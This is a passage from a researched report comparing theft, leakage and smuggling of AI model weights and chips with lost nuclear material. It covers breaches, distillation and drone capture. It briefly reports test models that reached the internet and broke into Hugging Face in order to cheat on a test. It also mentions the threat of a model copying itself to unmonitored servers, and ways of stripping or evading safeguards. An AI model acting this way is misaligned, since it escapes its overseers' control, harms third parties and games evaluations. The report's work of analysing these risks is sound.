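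The finding also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. A company that lost model weights would have even more reason to keep quiet, and it might not notice the loss at all.

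The closest case since then is a pair of breaches at Fireworks AI, which rents out computing for running and customising open-weight models. On 6 October 2026 the company found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached passwords and keys customers had stored with it (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). The company said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

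On 9 November Fireworks revised its description of that breach, saying investigators had found that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited number of accounts. In a second breach, on 24 October, attackers used a hacked cloud provider to get into Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying this breach involved tens of thousands of files.

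"Incomplete" could mean that pieces of the files were missing, in which case the models probably would not run. It could also mean that the files came from partway through training, in which case they might work nearly as well as the finished models. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on a Chinese technology site, takes the second view, describing the weights as unfinished. A partial file could still be useful, because companies often customise an open-weight model by training a small set of extra weights to add to it. A thief who had only the extra weights could legally download the rest.

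Either way, this was probably a long way from the theft of a frontier model, because Fireworks mainly serves models that anyone can download. Nobody has publicly linked any harm to the weights. The stolen keys, on the other hand, did a good deal of damage:

| Company | What the attacker reached | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a coding tool | Records of coding sessions, archived source code, customer support data | At most 5,000 users may have received a malicious program |
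| Notion, a workplace app | Transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Uber | Drivers' licence data | Uber notified several US states |

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker used a stolen key, which Cursor had given Fireworks, to copy a store of old coding sessions. A few of the sessions contained unredacted passwords, which the attacker used to get into other services that Cursor relied on. On 29 October the attacker planted a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in Cursor's store of add-ons, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor listed many kinds of lost data, but no model weights. David cautions that none of the companies' statements confirm that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

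Fireworks and its customers could revoke keys, isolate machines and call in the police, but they could not retrieve what the attackers had copied, and they took weeks to work out what that was. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) recounts that Fireworks reported a small loss on 2 November, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed this. The US Army made a similar mistake at Spring Valley when it declared the site clear with most of the buried items still in the ground, but it could keep digging until it found them.

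### Stolen secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took plans for building AI systems, but prosecutors have not mentioned him taking any models. From May 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing at the time. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Like Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium from the plant in Podolsk, Ding took a little at a time and knew how his employer checked for theft.

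Google discovered the main theft more than six months after it ended. In early December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded some files from China, and he signed a statement saying that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. It then searched his older network activity and found that he had uploaded more than a thousand files. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door, so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China.

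In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The conviction may deter other engineers, but neither it nor Ding's signed statement can establish that no copies survive. Police can weigh uranium that a thief returns, but they have no equivalent test for whether someone has deleted every copy of a file.

A more recent case at OpenAI involves allegations that are still unproven. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an engineer nine days later, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices. It also said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed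 or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

Secrets like these can help a rival build or steal a model, but the rival still needs chips, engineers and time. In that respect they are more like Aum Shinrikyo's knowledge of how to make sarin than a captured stock of shells.

### Using a model without permission

In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities. The same ability could help an attacker find unfixed flaws.

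That month Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online group had been using the model without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. They apparently got in through an outside contractor's systems. The users said they only wanted to play with the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. There is no documented harm, but the main evidence that the use was harmless is the users' own account.

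This loss was much easier to stop than the LLaMA leak because the weights were never taken. Anthropic could cut off the group's access and check its records to see what the group had asked for.

Criminals also steal access to hosted models and sell it. Fireworks attributed its October breaches to this trade, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes an investigation by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant. The thieves steal a company's keys and resell the access, leaving the company with the bill. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and some lost as much as $1 million before they cut off the thieves.

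Buyers of stolen access have also used it to hurt people. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had collected Microsoft customers' keys and sold access to the company's hosted image generator, along with software for bypassing its safeguards. Microsoft later said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The company could revoke the keys and seize the group's website, but it could not take back the images.

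A thief who uses a hosted model runs up someone else's bill, and that person may notice. Someone who runs stolen weights pays for the computing, so the owner never receives a suspicious bill.

### Copying a model through its answers

American officials have accused Chinese AI companies of copying US models through distillation, most fully in a joint warning from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

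According to the agencies, the companies hide the traffic by splitting it among many accounts and suppliers. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies also send requests through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide a customer's location. If a developer blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies particularly want the models' step-by-step reasoning, which teaches a new model more than answers alone. Moonshot AI allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

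The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of them to pass as busy ordinary users. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

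Some details of the agencies' warning do not make sense. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and given the wrong dates. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI copied, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use. The central accusation could still be true, but these errors are a reason not to rely on every item in the lists.

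The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' work and say that it greatly reduces the time and cost of building a frontier model. Good examples from a stronger model can make a big difference in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Developers use far less text in those stages, so the copied text can matter even though it is small by volume. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that.

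In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distilled copies of American models do not match the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned that the companies making the copies could strip out security measures. The documented harm is therefore mostly commercial, and it is hard to measure because the accused companies also do a great deal of their own research.

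A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's argument that distillation is a normal technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The agencies also call distillation legitimate in general, so much of the dispute is about how the companies got access. Opening thousands of fraudulent accounts breaks the developer's terms even if the training method is ordinary.

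Outsiders can occasionally extract some of a model's actual weights by asking it questions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues queried two small OpenAI models and calculated each model's last layer of weights from the replies, for less than $20. One layer is a small part of a model and cannot run by itself. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack. Developers can also close the accounts that distillers use, but they cannot retrieve answers they have already sent.

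### Tests that went out of bounds

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. Both companies' security teams noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems.

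Anthropic also disclosed test incidents that month. In these cases the developers kept the weights and could shut the models down, so they had not lost custody of the models, but they had failed to keep the models' behavior within limits. Hugging Face did lose control of some of its data, and securing the weights at OpenAI would not have prevented that.

### The cases by kind of loss

The table sorts the main cases by the kinds of loss that apply to weapons and materials. Distillation appears under unauthorised use because the alleged campaigns relied on access the developers had forbidden.

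| Kind of loss | AI case | How it came to light | What the owner could do | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | WizardLM-2, 2024 | The team realised it had missed a test | Withdraw its own copy | None known |
| Theft by outsiders | NovelAI, 2022 | The files appeared online | Announce the breach | Loss of an exclusive product |
| Theft by outsiders | Fireworks AI, 2026 | The company noticed misused credentials | Revoke keys, warn customers, call the police | Exposed personal data and a malicious program, but nothing linked to the weights |
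| Insider removal | LLaMA, 2023 (probably an approved user) | A public torrent | Send takedown requests | Little that anyone can link to the leaked copies |
| Insider removal | Miqu, 2024 | Users recognised the model's style | Ask for credit | None known |
| Insider removal | Google's designs, 2022–23 | Google learned of Ding's start-up | Cut off his access and support a prosecution | Commercial, with no reliable public estimate |
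| Capture | Russian drones with AI on board, recovered in Ukraine | Ukrainian analysts took them apart | Very little after the crash | None known from the models |
| Abandonment | No well-known case | – | – | – |
| Unrecorded loss | Impossible to list | – | – | Unknown |
| Unauthorised use in place | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A press report | Close the route and check the records | None known |
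| Unauthorised use in place | Resale of stolen access, 2024–26 | Bills and investigations | Revoke the keys | Bills of up to $1 million and abusive images |
| Unauthorised use in place | Alleged distillation by six Chinese companies, since 2024 | Developers and US agencies traced the accounts | Close the accounts | Cheaper rival models, though China disputes the charge |

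## What does an enemy or smuggler gain from captured AI hardware?

A captured drone usually carries a small AI model built for one job, while a server in a data centre may hold the weights of a frontier model. A smuggled AI chip holds no model, but its buyer can use it to run any model they have. Armies have captured many drones, and smugglers have moved thousands of chips. Nobody has publicly reported the capture of a server with a frontier model on it.

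### What captured drones gave away

In December 2011 an American RQ-170 Sentinel stealth drone came down in north-eastern Iran for reasons that are still unclear. The United States asked for it back. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could Iran copy the 'beast'?* quotes Iran's defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, who called the request impudent and complained that Washington had not apologised.

Accounts differ on how much Iran learned from the captured RQ-170 drone. According to The Aviationist's *Iran has flown its version of the captured U.S. stealthy RQ-170 drone* (2014), a video from February 2013 proved that Iran had read some of the drone's stored data. Iran displayed a supposed copy in May 2014 and said in November that one had flown. Industry sources in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* dismissed the copies as cheap mock-ups. But Iran later presented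 at least two drones that resemble the RQ-170, the Shahed-171 Simorgh and the Saegheh, according to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*. UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* reports that American forces later destroyed a Shahed-171 during strikes on Iran.

Iran therefore probably built working aircraft eventually, but a shape similar to the RQ-170's does not make them as hard to see on radar, because stealth also depends on coatings and materials that are much harder to copy. The RQ-170 is older than the neural networks that now guide some drones, so Iran is unlikely to have gained a useful AI model.

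Since 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service has documented AI computers in Russian weapons. RBC-Ukraine describes the service's findings on the V2U, a drone whose computer analyses camera images and handles targeting. The computer is a Chinese product built around a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots and similar machines. The drone had only one GPS module, probably because Ukrainian jamming works well, so it may navigate by comparing camera images with maps. It also carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which might let an operator control it through Ukraine's phone network.

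In August 2026 Ukraine reported finding an Nvidia Jetson computer module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) says analysts identified 35 electronic components in the missile. The intelligence service says only that the module "may indicate" AI in the missile. That caution is sensible, because the module can run an AI model but its presence doesn't prove that it was running one. Nvidia released this version of the module a year after it closed its Russian offices, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, and the company pointed out that many resellers sell used modules.

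From the captured weapons, Ukraine gained a list of parts, which helps officials pursue suppliers, and clues about how the weapons navigate, which help engineers send them off course. The computing power it gained was negligible, since anyone can buy a similar module for about the price of a laptop. There is no public evidence that Ukraine has copied a working AI model from one of these weapons and used it.

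Any model on such a module has to be small. The module in the missile has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 8 billion weights at two bytes each, and other software needs some of that space. A model that only spots vehicles in pictures can work with about 50 million weights. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is 125 times the module's upper limit and 20,000 times the size of the vehicle-spotting model.

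A small model can still be useful to the side that captures it. Engineers could show it thousands of altered pictures to find out which paint patterns or decoys fool it, and every other drone with the same model would probably make the same mistakes. If the drones' owner realised what had happened, it could retrain the model and update the rest of the fleet.

A captured field computer may not contain a model. If its user reached the model only through a hosted service, the captor gets a login and any messages saved on the machine. The owner can cancel the login but cannot take back the messages.

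### A server with a frontier model on it

A captor could get a complete frontier model from a server, but only if they can read what is on it. Developers can encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key on another machine. The server needs usable weights in its working memory to answer requests, but that memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Burglars who unplug and steal a server may therefore get disks they can't read. They may also get only part of the model, because developers often spread a large one across several machines. An army that takes a whole data centre, with the power on and the staff still inside, would have a much better chance of getting a complete, usable model.

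### Smuggled chips

Most smuggled AI chips are not stolen. A manufacturer sells them to a buyer who claims to be in a permitted country, and the buyer sends them on. The manufacturer gets paid, but the US government loses control of the chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. This kind of smuggling is closer to nuclear diversion, in which a declared owner secretly puts material to a forbidden use, than to theft.

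The largest known case involves servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. To satisfy auditors, the smugglers allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

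The table compares this case with four others. The quantities are allegations except in the Texas case, where the main defendant has admitted them.

| Case | Sent or ordered | Stopped or seized | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, 2024–25 | At least $510 million of servers sent to China in about three weeks | Unknown | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| EarthMade Computer, California, 2023–24 | More than $300 million of servers | Unknown | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
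| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, 2024–25 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including failed attempts | More than $50 million in equipment and cash | One company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Taiwan, charged in 2026 | 130 servers with B300 chips | 56 servers | Nine people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, 2023–25 | 400 A100 chips | 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers | Four people charged in November 2025 |

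One order in the Texas case was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each, according to court papers cited by The Wire China, so $160 million would buy roughly 6,900. In the California case, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers.

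The smuggling methods were fairly simple. Workers in the Texas case allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports that the Florida buyer was a supposed estate agency that never took part in a property deal. Of the 74 servers that got through in the Taiwan case, 50 went via Indonesia and 16 went straight to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. In November 2026 the US government said it would also require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

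Penalties for smuggling AI chips can be light. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese man to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export them (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Prosecutors have not announced the return of any chips that had reached China.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Taiwanese prosecutors can say that 74 servers reached China and 56 did not, but nobody could give such figures for copies of LLaMA. Chips are even easier to account for than uranium, because they can be counted individually and none are lost as residue in pipes. A warehouse's records should match its stock exactly, so a thief could not disguise thefts as processing losses, as Smirnov did. But the dummy servers show that counting is not enough. Nuclear inspectors also measure some of the material they count, and chip inspectors could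 similarly switch on a few servers and time them on a difficult calculation.

Like fissile material, advanced chips are scarce because few factories can make them. But each chip matters much less than a kilogram of plutonium, and companies legally sell millions a year. The US government allows some H200 chips into China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). How much harm smuggling H200s adds therefore depends partly on how many the buyer could have bought with a licence.

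Chips also need a lot of electricity. An H100 or H200 can draw about 700 watts, so the 2,400 chips in the Texas order would need about 1.7 megawatts before cooling. That is roughly the average use of 1,400 American homes. It would be hard to hide from an electricity company, but a Chinese company has no reason to enforce American law. A single eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and could run in a workshop without attracting attention.

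Unlike a model file, chips wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 8% would have failed in a year and half in about eight years. By comparison, cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years. The true rate of loss is probably lower, because restarting or repairing a chip can fix some faults, and workshops in Shenzhen, China, repair banned Nvidia chips. Still, a smuggler's customer has to keep buying to replace failed chips, which gives the authorities more chances to intervene. A thief has to copy a model only once, although running it still takes some chips.

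### Locks on bombs, models and chips

In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks inside the weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. It did this partly because it kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe. Later versions shut down after several wrong codes, and some weapons also let their guards destroy vital parts without causing a nuclear explosion.

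A lock of this kind disables a captured bomb, which mainly gives the owner time to search for it. The captor still has the fissile material, and a state with a weapons laboratory could eventually take the bomb apart and reuse the material.

Locks can also annoy the people who have to use them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the Air Force had set the codes for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force disputed this.

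Encrypting a model is similar to locking a bomb, and is better in one respect because an encrypted file contains nothing like the bomb's plutonium for a thief to salvage. But the thief can keep the file indefinitely, and if the key ever leaks, every copy becomes usable.

It is hard to run an encrypted model without exposing the key. In confidential computing, the chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area. To get the key, the chip must use a secret built in at the factory to prove to the owner's key server that it is genuine and running approved software. If the owner learns that someone has taken the machine, the server can refuse the next request for the key. More than 20 experts and industry leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-resistant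 hardware module for storing weights eighth. Both are listed as work still to be done, so developers cannot yet count on them.

These protections are weakest against someone who has physical possession of the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extract secrets that confidential computing relies on. Processor makers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks, which a captor would be free to try.

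Tamper response is meant to deal with that problem. When sensors detect someone opening the case, the device erases the key, as banks' security modules do. The sensors need power, and a rough landing or a clumsy repair could set them off by mistake. An enemy who captures ten identical drones can also ruin several while learning how to open the others.

A drone that has to work through jamming cannot fetch its decryption key from a distant server, so it has to carry the key on board. Anyone who captures the drone then gets the encrypted model and the key together. Erasing the key in a crash would help, but only if the erasing mechanism survives long enough to work.

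Encryption doesn't stop chip smuggling, because the buyer can run another model on the chips. Some American lawmakers want location checks instead. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

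A signal can limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip:

*Greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A smuggler could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and using it to answer from Singapore, or could disconnect the chip, so the authorities would have to treat a missing reply as suspicious.

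In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

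The bill might not lead to location signals, because the Commerce Department could choose inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would give smugglers time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the objection. Prosecutors say the smugglers were relabelling dummy servers the day before a government inspection.

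A location check could show that a chip is in China but could not bring it back. The manufacturer would have to build in a remote off switch to disable the chip from afar, as a nuclear lock disables a bomb. Nvidia rejected that idea in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit the switch and that customers would stop trusting American chips.

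## How much harm could the holder of a stolen model do?

To hurt anyone with a stolen model, a thief has to find hardware, get the model running, remove its safeguards, have a harmful aim and carry it out. This is much easier than turning stolen uranium into a bomb, but each requirement stops some thieves.

### From the file to the victim

To run a model at a useful speed, the chips need enough memory to hold all its weights:

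*Memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight*

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the model with 128 left for the text being processed. At two bytes per weight, the thief would need two such servers. At half a byte, four chips would be enough, though rounding the weights that heavily makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

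Eight chips would cost about $184,000 at the price in the Texas smuggling case, about $23,000 each. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $17,500 a month. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a successful ransomware gang can, and a state could easily. A frontier model might be several times larger and need several linked servers.

Getting the model to run takes some engineering. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organisation RAND, pointed out that the thief may need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its weights fit together, which the stolen file does not always include. He considers this a small obstacle compared with training. By his figures, training GPT-4 cost about $78 million, while running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per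 1,000 tokens. A thief would probably pay more per token, because commercial providers keep their servers busy and a thief's server may often be idle.

A little further training can remove a stolen model's refusals, after which the harm depends mostly on the thief's aims. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists possible motives including misuse, selling the model to a state, using an unreleased model to speed up research, and publishing it out of a belief in open software. Only some of these directly harm people. Banerjee also includes a case with no human thief, in which a model copies itself to servers that its developer does not monitor.

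The difficulty of the final step depends on the kind of attack. A hacker can do almost everything through a computer, so the model can do much of the work. Someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, as Aum Shinrikyo found with sarin.

| Step | Stolen model | Stolen uranium | Stolen radioactive source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get enough | One complete copy | About 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's measure | One capsule |
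| Find equipment | One or more servers, which the thief can rent | Specialised plants and explosives | Hand tools |
| Find skilled people | A few AI engineers | Experts in metallurgy, explosives and weapon design | None |
| Get past protection | Train the model to stop refusing | None, if the uranium is loose | Break the shielding and the capsule |
| Have a harmful aim | Usually needed | Needed | Not needed |
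| Cause harm | Fairly easy for hacking, hard for a biological weapon | Deliver and detonate the bomb | Touch it or stay near it |
| Use it again | As often as the hardware allows | No | Until it decays or someone recovers it |

A stolen model that sits forgotten on a disk hurts nobody, whereas forgotten radioactive sources have killed people.

### Estimating expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per year over a very long period. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

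*Expected harm = losses per year × chance that a capable and willing user gets the item × harm per use × number of uses*

Only radioactive sources have a record long enough to provide real figures. The UN's radiation committee counted 34 accidents and 42 deaths in 48 years, or about 0.7 accidents a year with an average of 1.24 deaths each. To be "capable and willing" here, a holder needed little more than the willingness to open a metal container. The table's first two inputs for radioactive sources are illustrative, but I chose them so that their product is 0.7. All the inputs for uranium and AI models are invented.

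| Item and use | Losses per year | Chance of a capable and willing user | Harm per use | Uses | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, opened by accident | 100 | 0.7% | 1.24 deaths | 1 | About 0.9 deaths |
| Uranium, made into a bomb | 0.05 | 1% | 50,000 deaths | 1 | 25 deaths |
| Model, used for hacking | 0.2 | 50% | $1,500 | 6,300 | About $950,000 |
| Model, used for a biological attack | 0.2 | 0.01% | 100,000 deaths | 1 | 2 deaths |

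If a server produces 1,000 tokens a second and each attempted break-in takes 5 million tokens, the thief can make about 17 attempts a day, or 6,300 in the first year. If 1.5% of attempts succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage, the average damage is $1,500 per attempt. Running the model on a second server would double the harm, whereas a thief can use a bomb's worth of uranium only once.

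The results for mass-casualty attacks depend almost entirely on the chance that someone is able and willing to carry one out, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance were 1% for the biological attack, the expected toll would be 200 deaths a year instead of 2. The uranium estimate is nearly as uncertain. No nuclear explosion from stolen material has occurred in eighty years, but that record is compatible with a rate of up to about 4% a year, or 2,000 expected deaths a year.

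The rate of loss is also uncertain, but a developer can lower it. Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident that each of them won't leak the model. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With five such employees, it would be about 90%.

The table counts all the harm done with the stolen item, but the theft itself may add much less. If hackers would succeed in 1% of attempts with a free open-weight model, compared with 1.5% with the stolen one, two-thirds of the damage would have happened anyway, and the theft would add about $315,000 a year.

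### What attackers already do with AI

Attackers can use AI effectively without a stolen frontier model. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026, described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that let AI agents find and exploit a target's weaknesses. For the AI itself, they rely on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to hosted models.

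Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be harder to detect.

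Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that AI was uncovering many more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both accounts could be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old flaws faster.

Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published in August 2026 for testing networks, is the tool that has attracted the most attention. It can direct almost any language model. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable and did not visibly resist when users described the work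 as security testing.

The harm is already considerable. Attackers used Artex to take personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Another campaign led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts, though they may not all have succeeded. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms cannot keep up with the attacks, while others dispute that there is a general shortage.

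It is easy to blame AI for too much harm. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence that Artex had caused any of the outages that hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks within days of the FBI's alert.

Attackers can give AI agents very simple instructions. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said many attackers get good results from older models and start a new session if the model refuses.

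Some of these attackers steal computing instead of buying it. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal keys to AI services, then charging the search for more keys to the stolen accounts. This suggests that hardware costs matter even to criminals, and that many would rather use someone else's account than run a stolen model themselves.

One large advantage of stealing a model, for an attacker, is that the developer can't cut off access to it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. The company banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably no way to notice the campaign.

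### What experiments show about biological weapons

Evidence on biology comes almost entirely from experiments, and the results depend on the task. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper. That year, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored an average of 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards averaged 63%.

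A trial of practical laboratory work produced a much less alarming result. In the study, published in February 2026, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. The participants spent eight weeks on harmless tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

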